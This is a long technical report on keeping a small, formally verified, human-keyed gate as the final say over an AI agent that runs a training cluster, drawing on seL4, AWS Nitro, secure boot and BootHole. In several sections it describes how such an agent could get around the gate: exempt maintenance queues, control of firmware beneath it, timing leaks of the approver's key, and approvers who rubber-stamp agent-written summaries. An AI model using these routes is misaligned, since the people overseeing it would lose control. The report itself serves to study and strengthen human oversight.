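# Keeping a Small Human-Controlled Root of Trust Inside Autonomous AI Systems

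## What a human-controlled root of trust would have to do

In computer security, a root of trust is the hardware, code or key on which all later checks depend and which nothing else in the system checks. Most phones, laptops and servers have one, usually inside a chip, which lets them refuse to run altered software at start-up. A similar design could help people keep control of AI systems that do most of their own work. People would keep control of one small part of the system, called the trusted component in this report, which would be simple enough to examine completely and would act only on keys that people hold. The few actions that matter most would need its final approval.

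People have already handed over a large amount of work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The evaluation group METR rates agents by the length of the software tasks they are predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the group's current tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

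### A cluster with one gate

Suppose a company trains AI models on its own cluster of several thousand processors, and an AI agent runs the cluster. The agent schedules jobs, installs updates, takes broken machines out of service, monitors training runs, and restarts the ones that crash. People have kept only the decision to start a new training run. No new run may start until a trusted component finds a valid human signature on the plan for that run.

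The example is only a little ahead of practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that take on more and more of the company's research, while people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. So machines have largely taken over the monitoring of runs, but not the decision to start them.

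Three ordinary technologies make the gate possible. One is the cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a string. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved plan can therefore tell whether the plan on the machine is the same one.

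A digital signature links a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, keeping one secret (the private key) and publishing the other (the public key). To sign a file, the signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but cannot feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer read the file or was human. "A valid human signature" is shorthand for a valid signature under a key that a human is supposed to control, and whether it came from a human depends on who actually controls the key.

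Firmware is software stored in a device that runs before, or beneath, the operating system. The first instructions a processor executes when it powers on are firmware, and disks and network cards have their own. Nawab points out in *What is a Root of Trust (RoT)?*, an introduction for the security company Teleport, that malicious code at this level can hide from the operating system and survive a complete wipe of the disk.

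To pass the gate, the agent writes a plan that lists the code, the data, the number of processors and the duration. A person reviews the plan and signs it. The trusted component hashes the plan, uses the public key it holds to check that the signature matches the hash, and releases the processors if it does. If the signature is missing or does not match, the processors stay idle.

### Where the checking stops

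The gate's answer is only as reliable as the program that computes it. Firmware can check that program before running it, and earlier firmware can check later firmware, but this series of checks has to end at a root of trust. Nawab describes the usual order, which begins at power-on, when the processor runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip's read-only memory. That code verifies the firmware's signature using a public key that is also fixed in the hardware. The firmware then verifies the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), and the bootloader verifies the core of the operating system, which in turn validates its drivers and libraries. If any check fails, the start-up halts or another planned response is triggered.

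The US standards agency NIST, in the definition that Nawab quotes, calls a hardware root of trust "inherently trusted". It has to be trusted this way because nothing in the machine checks the read-only code or the fixed key, and if either is bad, every later check may pass without proving anything. The cluster has two such keys. One belongs to the company's approvers and controls which training runs may start. In most hardware, the other belongs to the manufacturer and controls which firmware may run underneath the gate, so the company relies on a root that is under human control but not its own.

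The trusted computing base, or TCB, is a wider notion that covers everything in a system whose failure could break its security. The US Department of Defense used the term in its 1980s evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. Schafer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a participant's account of the writing, dates the final orange draft to 15 August 1983. For the cluster, the TCB includes the gate program, the root beneath it, the processor, the operating system if the gate runs on one, the software that switches processors on, and the laptop on which the approver reads the plan. A gate of two thousand lines can be part of a TCB of many millions, so calling the trusted component small is ambiguous without specifying which of the two was counted.

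The word "trusted" tends to mislead here because in ordinary speech it is praise. In security engineering, it means only that the system's security depends on the component. A night guard with the only key to a vault is trusted, whatever the guard's record, because the vault's contents depend on what the guard does. A component is "trustworthy" if it deserves that reliance, on evidence that someone could produce. Engineers want the trusted set to be small because each member is a liability that somebody must show to be trustworthy. The essay *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* credits the Orange Book with the observation that a smaller trusted computing base (TCB) is easier to make trustworthy.

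### Anderson's three requirements

The standard account of what a gate needs is older than the Orange Book. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a panel to work out how. Anderson (1972) wrote up the panel's answer in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Until then defenders had mostly tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. The panel worried about the malicious user, who has every right to be on the system, can write and run arbitrary programs there, and may use them to seize control. A perimeter is useless against such a user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of programs.

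The agent in the cluster is in this position, since it has legitimate access and its job is to write programs. A system designed against a malicious user does not depend on the user's intentions, so the design does not need to assume that the agent is malicious.

Anderson's remedy is the reference monitor. The system distinguishes subjects (users and running programs) from the objects they act on (files, devices, other programs). A table lists which operations (read, write, execute) an outside authority has allowed each subject to perform on each object. The reference monitor checks every attempted operation against the table. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* still uses these terms to describe how an operating system enforces access. In the cluster, the subject is the agent, the object is a block of processors, the operation is "start a training run", and the table entry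 is "only with a signature".

Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that does the comparing:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus themselves, and must then be tamper-proof and small as well.
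- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Security engineers now call the second of these complete mediation. Designers lose it more easily than the others, and Anderson gave an example. The Honeywell 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write a disk, and most of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the register's check. Protection then depended on GCOS III itself, which was not trustworthy. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely, and testers had already broken into it in a number of exercises.

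The register also shows that a component can be present without being authoritative. The register worked correctly and was switched on whenever an ordinary program ran, but it did not govern what happened when the operating system acted on that program's behalf. In the cluster, a gate is present but not authoritative if it logs "no valid signature" and the scheduler starts the run anyway. It is authoritative only if the run cannot start unless the gate allows it. A diagram of the system will often look the same in both cases.

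### Six conditions

The claim that the trusted component keeps the final say can now be put as six conditions, each stated for the cluster:

1. The component is correct. It releases processors for a run when a valid signature covers that run, and at no other time.
2. It starts unaltered. The code that runs after power-on is the code that people examined.
3. People can check it from a distance. An approver in another city can obtain good evidence that this component, and no substitute, is the one at work.
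4. Nothing can bypass it, either by going around it or by changing it while it runs.
5. The people who hold the keys understand what they approve.
6. It keeps its authority as the system around it grows more capable.

Anderson's requirements mostly cover correctness, an unaltered start and the absence of a bypass. For the reference monitor, he explicitly assumed that the system has positively identified its users, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that the communication lines are secure and that the hardware works. These assumptions were reasonable in 1972 because other Air Force offices handled those matters. In the cluster, those matters are most of the difficulty, because the agent may run the communication lines, and identifying a key's owner doesn't show whether the owner understood the request.

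All six requirements are necessary because the component could fail without any one of them, even if it met the other five. If the component is incorrect, a bug in the code that reads the plan might let an approval for a ten-processor test release ten thousand processors. Testing provides limited assurance. Anderson observed of "tiger teams", which were commissioned to attack systems, that a failed attack would show only that the system's security was unknown, and that no known team had yet failed. Proving the code correct is better where feasible, as it was for the operating-system kernel seL4.

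A proof covers the component's source code, but the machine runs a copy that may differ from it. The component therefore has to start unaltered, because one of the agent's routine updates may have installed a version that nobody examined. The compiler that translates the code into machine instructions can also alter it, so Anderson wanted compilers either certified free of hidden "trap doors" or subject to an independent check of their output.

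Humans need to be able to check remotely that the right component is running. Without that check, they still have the final say if the right component is running and nothing can bypass it, but only by luck, and they could not tell if they had lost it. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* gives the example of an attacker who replaces a tiny, well-built signing service with a tiny lookalike. The two look the same from outside, so an approver could withhold a signature from the lookalike without knowing that this blocks nothing.

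A bypass might be as ordinary as a maintenance queue that is exempt from the gate so that engineers can test new processors quickly. A training run sent through that queue needs no signature. A bypass may also come from the layer beneath the gate. An operating system can keep programs apart because it runs below them, and the same essay stresses that a boundary means something only to whoever controls the layer beneath it. An agent that installs the cluster's firmware may control the layer beneath the gate.

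Suppose every technical part works perfectly, but the approver receives forty plans a day, each with a summary written by the agent, and signs them all. The gate opens only for valid signatures, and these are valid, yet the agent is deciding which runs take place. Hashes and signatures can't settle who should hold the keys or what those people would need to see. Nawab likewise says that a root of trust does not assess a model's behaviour or determine whether the model is safe.

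The last condition concerns the growth of the system. The company put its gate on training runs because, at the time, a new run was how a system became more powerful. Later the agent may improve itself by some means that nobody classed as a training run. Or the company may come to depend on the agent so heavily that it can no longer realistically refuse a request, even though the key still works. Growth also makes the other five conditions harder to meet. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who reasons that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to discover and exploit, every unnecessary piece of a TCB becomes that much more of a liability. A component that was correct enough to withstand earlier attackers may not withstand a more capable agent.

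The claim requires all six conditions to hold, so moderate confidence in each gives little confidence in the claim. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all six would hold about 53% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and the conditions are surely not independent. A careful company will probably do well on several at once, which improves the odds that all six hold. But a more capable agent makes all of them harder to meet, so they may also fail together.

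The bar has to be this high because the trusted component matters only when the agent would start a run that the humans would not, and in that case one unguarded route is enough to bypass it. A cluster with an unguarded maintenance queue can run for years without harm if its agent never tries to start a forbidden run, but then the agent's good behaviour, rather than the gate, is keeping the company safe.

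## Making the trusted component small and proving it correct

The first condition, correctness, requires the cluster's gate to release processors for signed runs and at no other time. It is harder to check that the gate never releases them without a signature. If the gate wrongly refuses a signed run, an engineer complains within the hour, but a flaw that lets an unsigned run through can go unnoticed for years because nobody presents an unsigned plan in normal use.

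Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this argument in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists design principles that security engineers still cite. The first, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access paths, so somebody has to inspect the protection code line by line, which only works if the code is short and simple.

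Fault rates give an idea of how short the code should be. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites an estimate that software has six faults per thousand lines on average, and between half a fault and one fault per thousand at best. A gate of two thousand lines would have about twelve faults at the average rate and one at the lowest rate. A few careful people can hope to find twelve faults. The Linux kernel had 26 million lines at the time of the study, so it would have 13,000 faults even at half a fault per thousand lines.

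The gate also depends on the software beneath it, which can be enormous. In *Broken Trust*, a talk for the firmware-security company Binarly, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) put a laptop's UEFI firmware at about 7.1 million lines of C. (UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts most PCs and servers.) They used the tool IDA Pro to reconstruct approximate C from the machine code and then counted the lines, so the figure is comparable only with others obtained the same way. By this method, a default build of the Linux kernel came to 6.5 million lines, and the database program SQLite to 183,000. They also found at least one high-severity vulnerability in 98% of the firmware released in 2025.

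### From monolithic kernels to microkernels

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault anywhere in it can undo the protection of everything else, as Anderson's panel had seen with GCOS III. Linux, Windows and macOS are monolithic, meaning their file systems, network software and device drivers mostly run inside the kernel.

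A microkernel keeps only the basic mechanisms in privileged mode, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them. Drivers and file systems run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, called servers, and each server gets only the access its job requires. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege. A network driver can reach the network card and little else, so an attacker who takes over the driver gains control of little more than the card.

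The separation slows the system down. In a monolithic system, a program that wants a file enters and leaves the kernel, which takes two switches of processor mode. A microkernel requires four, plus two switches between programs. Microkernels of the 1980s had a reputation for being slow, and IBM's Workplace OS, built on one of them, became a two-billion-dollar failure. The L4 microkernel of 1993 largely solved this problem. A message and its reply typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles on L4, a fraction of a microsecond on modern hardware.

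To estimate how much this design improves security, Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux flaws that the public vulnerability database rated as critical in late 2017 (9.0 or more out of 10). They considered how each flaw would have affected a hypothetical bug-free application with a security-critical job if Linux's functions had run on a microkernel. The application needed a network connection, stored files and a display. Two of the three researchers judged every flaw separately, assuming the worst outcome that its description allowed, and the third settled their disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to judge, which left 112.

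Of these, 33 (29%) would not have affected the application at all on a microkernel. One of the 33 was in a driver for a wireless peripheral. On Linux, an attacker could use it to crash the kernel and perhaps take it over, but on a microkernel the driver would have been a separate program with no control over anything the application used. Another 12 flaws (11%) were in code for tasks that any kernel has to do itself, such as managing memory tables. A microkernel could have had those flaws too, unless somebody had proved it correct.

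In 19 cases (17%), the attacker could only have shut down one service. In 43 (38%), the attacker could still have read or altered data through a service the application relied on, but not taken over the machine. The last five (4%) would have been as bad as before. One was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver had legitimate access to an internal connection, which also let an attacker replace unsigned start-up software and gain control before any kernel was running.

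For a gate, the study's more relevant figure is the 40% of flaws that a verified microkernel would have removed entirely. The headline figure, that 96% would no longer have been critical, is too generous for this use. Biggs and colleagues counted the display among the essential services because an attacker who controls what people see can trick them, and an approver who reads a plan on a screen and then signs it can be tricked in the same way.

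The percentages are also uncertain. Heiser is one of the creators of seL4, the verified microkernel in the comparison, so the judges had a stake in the result. They compared a real system with a hypothetical one, whose new servers would have had flaws of their own. They assumed that the application encrypts and signs whatever it hands to a service, which few applications do. They estimated the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. These problems probably don't reverse the result, because most of the flaws were in drivers and services that don't need full control over the machine.

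### What the seL4 team proved

If a kernel is small enough, people can prove it correct as well as read it carefully. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported the first complete formal verification of a general-purpose kernel, a machine-checked proof that its code meets a written specification. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification (4,900 lines) describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification (13,000 lines) adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics. The third description is the C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed.

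The team proved a property called refinement. Let *s* be a state of the C program and σ the corresponding state of the specification. Refinement requires that whenever a step of the C program leads from *s* to *s′*, the specification permits a step from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to *s′*. If this holds for every step, the C program can never do anything that the specification rules out. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

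Their model lets programs running on the kernel do anything, whether benign, buggy or malicious. The theorem therefore holds against Anderson's malicious user, and against an AI agent in the same position, however clever the attacker is. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no sequence of requests, including those that even a large test suite would miss, can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

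Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. For example, in seL4, if a permission to reply to a program exists, that program must be waiting for a reply. The team proved more than 150 invariants. In the first stage of the proof, from the abstract to the executable specification, they took 80% of the effort.

Invariants also help explain why size matters much more for proof than for ordinary programming. A new feature has to preserve every existing invariant, and any new invariant it needs has to hold across all the existing code. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a specification of size *n* into *k* independent modules would ideally reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)², or *n*²/*k*. But he adds that a truly minimal microkernel doesn't have much to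 split, because its functions depend heavily on each other.

### The price of the proof

The proof came to 200,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the project at about 25 person-years, including design and documentation. Klein and colleagues attribute about 20 of those to the proof. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into proof work specific to seL4.

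They expected that building a second kernel and proving it correct would take eight person-years, about twice the estimate for a conventional kernel with no assurance. That was probably optimistic. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, later put the cost at about five times that of good conventional engineering.

For this money the team found 160 defects in the C code. Testing and student projects uncovered 16 of them before the C verification began in earnest, and the verification uncovered the other 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the interrupt hardware returned a particular value when no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code checked for a different value. Simple mistakes like this were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The total is about 18 defects per thousand lines, in new code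 that specialists had written from a very precise specification. A small team that carefully writes a small gate should therefore not assume that it is correct.

Changing proved code also means updating its proof, which can take longer than the change itself. When the team added a new request that combined several existing ones, they designed and wrote it in a day and adjusted the proof in under a week. A larger change, which added interrupts and fuller memory management, took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove. An organisation that wants a proved gate therefore has a strong reason to avoid changing it, and to keep anything that changes often outside it.

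The method also doesn't scale to the systems that most people use. *microkernels really do improve security* (Heiser's blog microkerneldude, 2018) applies the quadratic rule to code size and calls verifying Linux "completely out of the question". Linux had about 3,000 times as much code as seL4, so verifying it would take roughly nine million times the effort, or on the order of 100 million person-years. That estimate assumes that people write the proofs, as they did for seL4, and AI systems that write proofs may greatly reduce it.

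### What the proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues openly stated what their proof did not cover. Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified, and the other 1,200 are the boot code that sets up the kernel. The table compares the proof's gaps in 2009 with the position in 2026, as Heiser and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describe it.

| Part of the system | 2009 | 2026 |
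|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Assumption | Automatic proof that its output matches the C, on some processor types |
| Assembly code | Assumption (600 lines) | Assumption (about 340 lines on Arm) |
| Boot code | Assumption (1,200 lines) | Assumption |
| Management of caches and address translation | Assumption | Assumption |
| Hardware | Assumption | Assumption |
| Security of the specification | High-level proof about access control, with no link yet to the C code | Proofs of integrity, availability and confidentiality that carry over to the code |
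| Several processor cores at once | Outside the proof | Work in progress |

Anderson wanted an independent check of compiler output, and seL4 now has one. The team compiles seL4 with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and is probably buggy. A separate set of tools now proves that the machine code GCC produced for seL4 has the same meaning as the C that the team verified, so a compiler mistake would make the check fail. Altogether, the proofs now run to well over a million lines.

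Klein and colleagues concede a cynic's point that a proof like theirs only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification, but they answer that the specification is a third the size of the code and easier to think about. The later security proofs go further by showing that the specification has properties that people want. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, availability means that it cannot take away another program's resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn what it has no permission to learn. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported in 2026 that the confidentiality proof now extends to 64-bit Arm processors.

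These proofs concern the kernel, and the gate that runs on it would need its own proof. The gate's specification could still be wrong in ways that no proof would catch. Suppose it required a valid signature on the plan for every run, but did not require that each signature count only once. One approval could then start a hundred runs, and the gate would still provably meet its specification. Whether the approved run was a good idea is beyond any such specification. Even for seL4, Sison (2026) notes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the proofs do not establish quite what developers would expect after reading the kernel's reference manual.

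The remaining assumptions do fail in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed two flaws that affected verified configurations, both in parts that the proofs assume to be correct. One was in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors. It had been in every earlier version, and a program with enough permissions could use it to crash the whole system. The other was in the code that switches between programs, and could let one program overwrite a single hardware register that belonged to another. A third and worse flaw, which could have given an attacker control of the kernel, was in an unverified x86 configuration. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and Anthropic had reported a number of the issues it fixed.

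This record supports the method better than a clean one would have. None of the three flaws contradicted a theorem, and the two in verified configurations were in places that the published list of assumptions had already named. Anyone who relies on seL4 knows which few hundred or few thousand lines to worry about. But the record also shows that a formally verified system can still have critical flaws, and people who hear "formally verified" may well assume it can't.

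Many devices have direct memory access, meaning they can write to memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave, since one of them could overwrite the kernel. When the group presented its information-flow proof in a talk for the research institute NICTA (2013), the theorem required direct memory access to be off. This is particularly awkward for an AI training cluster, which is full of devices that use it, including AI processors and fast network cards, and the agent writes the programs that run on them. Additional hardware can restrict which memory a device may reach, but then that hardware and its settings have to be right too. It is probably simpler to run the gate on a small machine of its own, away from the processors it controls. A single-core machine would also suit the current proofs.

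seL4 is only a kernel and comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, so whoever builds the gate would still have to supply them and keep them small. Heiser gives an example from LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware.

### Why timing needs separate treatment

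The confidentiality proof rules out leaks only through channels included in its model of the machine, and that model has no clock. Suppose two programs on one processor share a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. When the first program reads something, its data may push the second program's data out of the cache. Some of the second program's reads then take longer, and from the pattern it can infer which data the first program used. If the first program's choice of data depended on a secret key, the second program gets information about the key through what security engineers call a timing channel, without reading any memory it is forbidden to read.

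A proof about what a program computes doesn't rule out timing leaks, because the program computes the right answer whether it takes 200 cycles or 300. A more detailed proof of the same kind would not help much either. Verifiers reason from the processor's instruction set, which is the manufacturer's specification of what each instruction does. Heiser points out that instruction sets deliberately leave out how long anything takes, so that manufacturers can make faster chips. Without a hardware guarantee about timing, verifiers have no basis for a proof about it. Sison reports that the work on proving seL4 free of timing leaks through the processor's internal state relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The processor would have to give the kernel a reliable way to clear or divide any internal state that programs share.

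The seL4 group has worked out upper bounds on the kernel's running time, most recently for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors. These bounds help a helicopter's controls respond in time, but they don't stop information from leaking through timing, since a program's running time can vary a great deal without exceeding the bound.

Timing channels threaten some parts of the cluster much more than others. The gate checks signatures with a public key, so it holds no secret worth stealing. The private key is on the approver's side. If it were on a machine that also ran the agent's programs, a timing leak could eventually reveal it and let the agent sign its own approvals. The gate would accept those signatures even if it were working correctly, because they would be valid.

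### Splitting an existing system: AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

The seL4 team designed their kernel for proof from the start, but Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, had to start with a large existing system. Its Nitro Hypervisor lets several customers' virtual machines share one server, and had kept those machines apart since 2017. AWS had not designed it for verification, and it also contained business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features.

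AWS put the code that enforces isolation between virtual machines in a separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes it as a separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal component that keeps compartments apart and leaves all other decisions to other components. The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates their resources, schedules them and moves them between servers, but it no longer has the privileges to access a customer's machine directly. Instead, it has to send a request to the engine, which checks every request before acting on it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that the engine runs beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach.

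This is the most useful precedent for the cluster, because the company could treat its scheduler the same way. The scheduler and the agent would still decide where each job goes, and would lose only the ability to switch on processors for a new training run. Nobody would have to verify the scheduler, because a fault in it could waste time or stop work but could not start an unsigned run.

AWS put the engine into general use in June 2026, on all servers with its Graviton5 processor. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what the company proved:

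- Confidentiality and integrity: no unauthorised party can read or modify a virtual machine's private data.
- Functional correctness: each verified request does what its specification describes.
- Absence of runtime errors: the code never stops on an error such as a missing value.
- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

The specifications are detailed enough to cover a virtual processor's request to switch itself on, even though it must already be on to make the request. The engine must return a fixed error code and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement provides much of the value, because an engine that returned the right code but also changed something else would fail the proof.

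The model and proofs total about 330,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, up from 260,000 when AWS announced the engine in December 2025. They do not yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the proofs cover the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. The proofs did not yet cover management of attached PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. AWS has verified much of one component of the hypervisor and arranged for the rest to have no direct access to customers' data, which is narrower than Saidi's description of Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

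AWS's proof rests on some stronger assumptions than seL4's. It relies on the Rust compiler to translate the engine correctly, whereas seL4 has a separate check of that step on some processor types. But seL4's proofs still cover only one core, while Graviton5 has 192, and AWS used two further verification tools to prove correct the locks that coordinate work between cores. Outsiders can check less of AWS's work, because the seL4 code and proofs have been public since 2014, while AWS said at launch only that it planned to let third parties inspect its own.

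### A red team aboard a helicopter

The best-known trial of a verified kernel against real attackers was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Klein and colleagues describe the trial in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. Engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on seL4 and divided its software into compartments. They put critical functions such as flight planning in some compartments and ran the older and proprietary software in a Linux virtual machine that nobody had to trust.

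The program gave a red team, a group of professional attackers, root access to the Linux virtual machine. This meant complete control of everything inside it, as though an earlier attack from outside had already succeeded. The team tried to break out of the virtual machine and interfere with the rest of the helicopter's systems, but failed. The same team had successfully attacked the baseline versions of the program's test vehicles. According to Heiser, DARPA invited anyone at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to try something similar with a drone, and nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

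Anderson's warning about failed attacks applies here too, and Klein and colleagues agree that their result "does not prove security". It does support the proof in one respect. The theorem already covers every request that a program inside the virtual machine could make to the kernel, so the red team tested whether the assumptions held on an actual machine and whether the engineers had set up the compartments properly. The system withstood this team's attacks in both respects.

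Like the red team, the cluster's agent would have full control of a large Linux system next to a small component it must not touch. But an agent might have other ways to attack. The red team had root access to a virtual machine, which runs above the kernel, so the exercise tested little of what lies below the kernel. It does not show what would happen if the attacker also supplied the firmware, as an agent that installs the cluster's updates might. The exercise also did not test misuse of the permitted channels. If a compartment is allowed to send a new destination to the flight planner, the kernel will deliver the message even if the destination is a bad one.

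seL4's proofs still assume that some parts of the system are correct, including its boot code. In the Biggs study, the touchscreen flaw let an attacker compromise the system below the kernel by replacing start-up software. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* requires each stage of boot code to be both correct and unmodified. A proof can show that the code is correct, but not that the machine has loaded it unmodified.

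## Secure boot and the problem of withdrawing approval

Secure boot, a start-up process that runs only code with an approved signature, is the usual way to stop a machine from loading modified code. For the cluster, it addresses the second condition, that the trusted component starts unaltered. Secure boot is fairly good at rejecting code that nobody approved, but much worse at rejecting code that was approved years ago and has since been found to be flawed.

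### What the firmware checks

On PCs and servers, the UEFI firmware makes the first checks, using two lists stored in the machine. The allowed list, called db, contains hashes of approved programs and certificates of approved signers. A certificate is a public key packaged with its owner's name and an expiry date. The forbidden list, called dbx, has the same kinds of entries for programs and signers that have lost approval. The firmware checks dbx first and blocks any program that matches. It runs any other program only if it matches an entry in db.

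The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides start-up into six phases. The firmware prepares the basic hardware, turns on the Secure Boot checks, loads drivers for storage, graphics and networking, and chooses a disk to start from. In the last two phases, the bootloader runs and starts the operating system's kernel. Each stage checks only the next, so a bootloader that skips its check can start any kernel, and the firmware does no further checks. Some machines also have a fast start-up mode in which the firmware skips checks on parts that have not changed.

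### Whose approval counts

Changing either list requires a signature made with a key exchange key, and changing the set of key exchange keys requires a signature made with the platform key. Each machine has one platform key, which typically belongs to the manufacturer. The key exchange keys normally belong to the manufacturer and to Microsoft. Owners can often install their own keys, but few do. The scheme is secure only if the private keys stay secret, but some manufacturers have shipped machines with leaked test keys.

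Microsoft has two main certificates in most machines' db, one for Windows and one for boot software from other companies. Any company can send a boot program to Microsoft for review, and once Microsoft signs it, the program will start on the great majority of PCs and servers. This saves every manufacturer from dealing with every software company. The security company ESET notes in *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* that this arrangement also means Microsoft effectively decides what most machines may run at start-up.

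Linux did not fit this arrangement well. Dozens of organisations publish their own versions of Linux, called distributions, and each builds its own bootloader, usually from GRUB 2. Sending every new build to Microsoft would take too long, so the distributions use a shim, a small program that contains the distribution's own certificate. Microsoft reviews and signs the shim, so the firmware accepts it. The shim checks GRUB 2 against the distribution's certificate, and GRUB 2 then checks the kernel. This lets the distribution release new bootloaders and kernels under its own key without sending each one to Microsoft.

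The drawback of this convenience is that by signing one shim, Microsoft approves everything the distribution ever signs with the matching key, including programs that did not exist when Microsoft reviewed the shim.

### BootHole and the size of the forbidden list

Approving a program takes one signature, which travels with the file. To withdraw the approval, somebody has to add an entry to the dbx of every machine that might run the file. The entry must fit in the space available, and if it arrives before the machine has a replacement for the revoked program, the machine will not start.

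In July 2020 the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that raised all of these difficulties. Eclypsium's *There's a Hole in the Boot* describes BootHole, a mistake its researchers Mickey Shkatov and Jesse Michael found in the way GRUB 2 reads its configuration file. The file is plain text and usually unsigned, so an attacker with administrator rights could alter it without invalidating any signature and take control of the start-up. Almost every signed version of GRUB 2 had the flaw, and the researchers knew of more than 80 affected shims. Windows machines without GRUB 2 were exposed too. They accepted Microsoft's signature on the shims, so an attacker could install a signed shim and a flawed copy of GRUB 2.

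The revocation added three certificates and 150 hashes to dbx. According to the shim project's *SBAT.md*, these took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that a machine typically has for revocations, and earlier entries brought the total to almost 15 kB. That left room for only one more event of that size. Michael Brown, a developer of the network-boot program iPXE, wrote that dbx allows only a single-digit number of revocation events, ever (Brown, in *[efi] Include Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) metadata*). Revoking Microsoft's own certificate would have taken a single entry but also blocked many sound programs, including the firmware on add-in cards.

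BootHole disproved the assumption that flawed programs would be rare enough to list one at a time, because it affected GRUB 2, shared code that many organisations had built and signed in many versions. The assumption may have been reasonable for one company's mistake in one product.

Microsoft also had good reason to move slowly. In February 2020, it tried to revoke a single bootloader, from a Kaspersky rescue disk, but withdrew the update after it caused errors on machines from several manufacturers and left some unusable. For BootHole, Microsoft therefore began with an optional update that administrators could install by hand. Several companies' security teams searched the rest of GRUB 2 for flaws to avoid repeating the process six months later, but another round of flaws followed in 2021 (Ubuntu's *GRUB2 Secure Boot Bypass 2021* (2021)).

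### BlackLotus: a patched program that stayed approved

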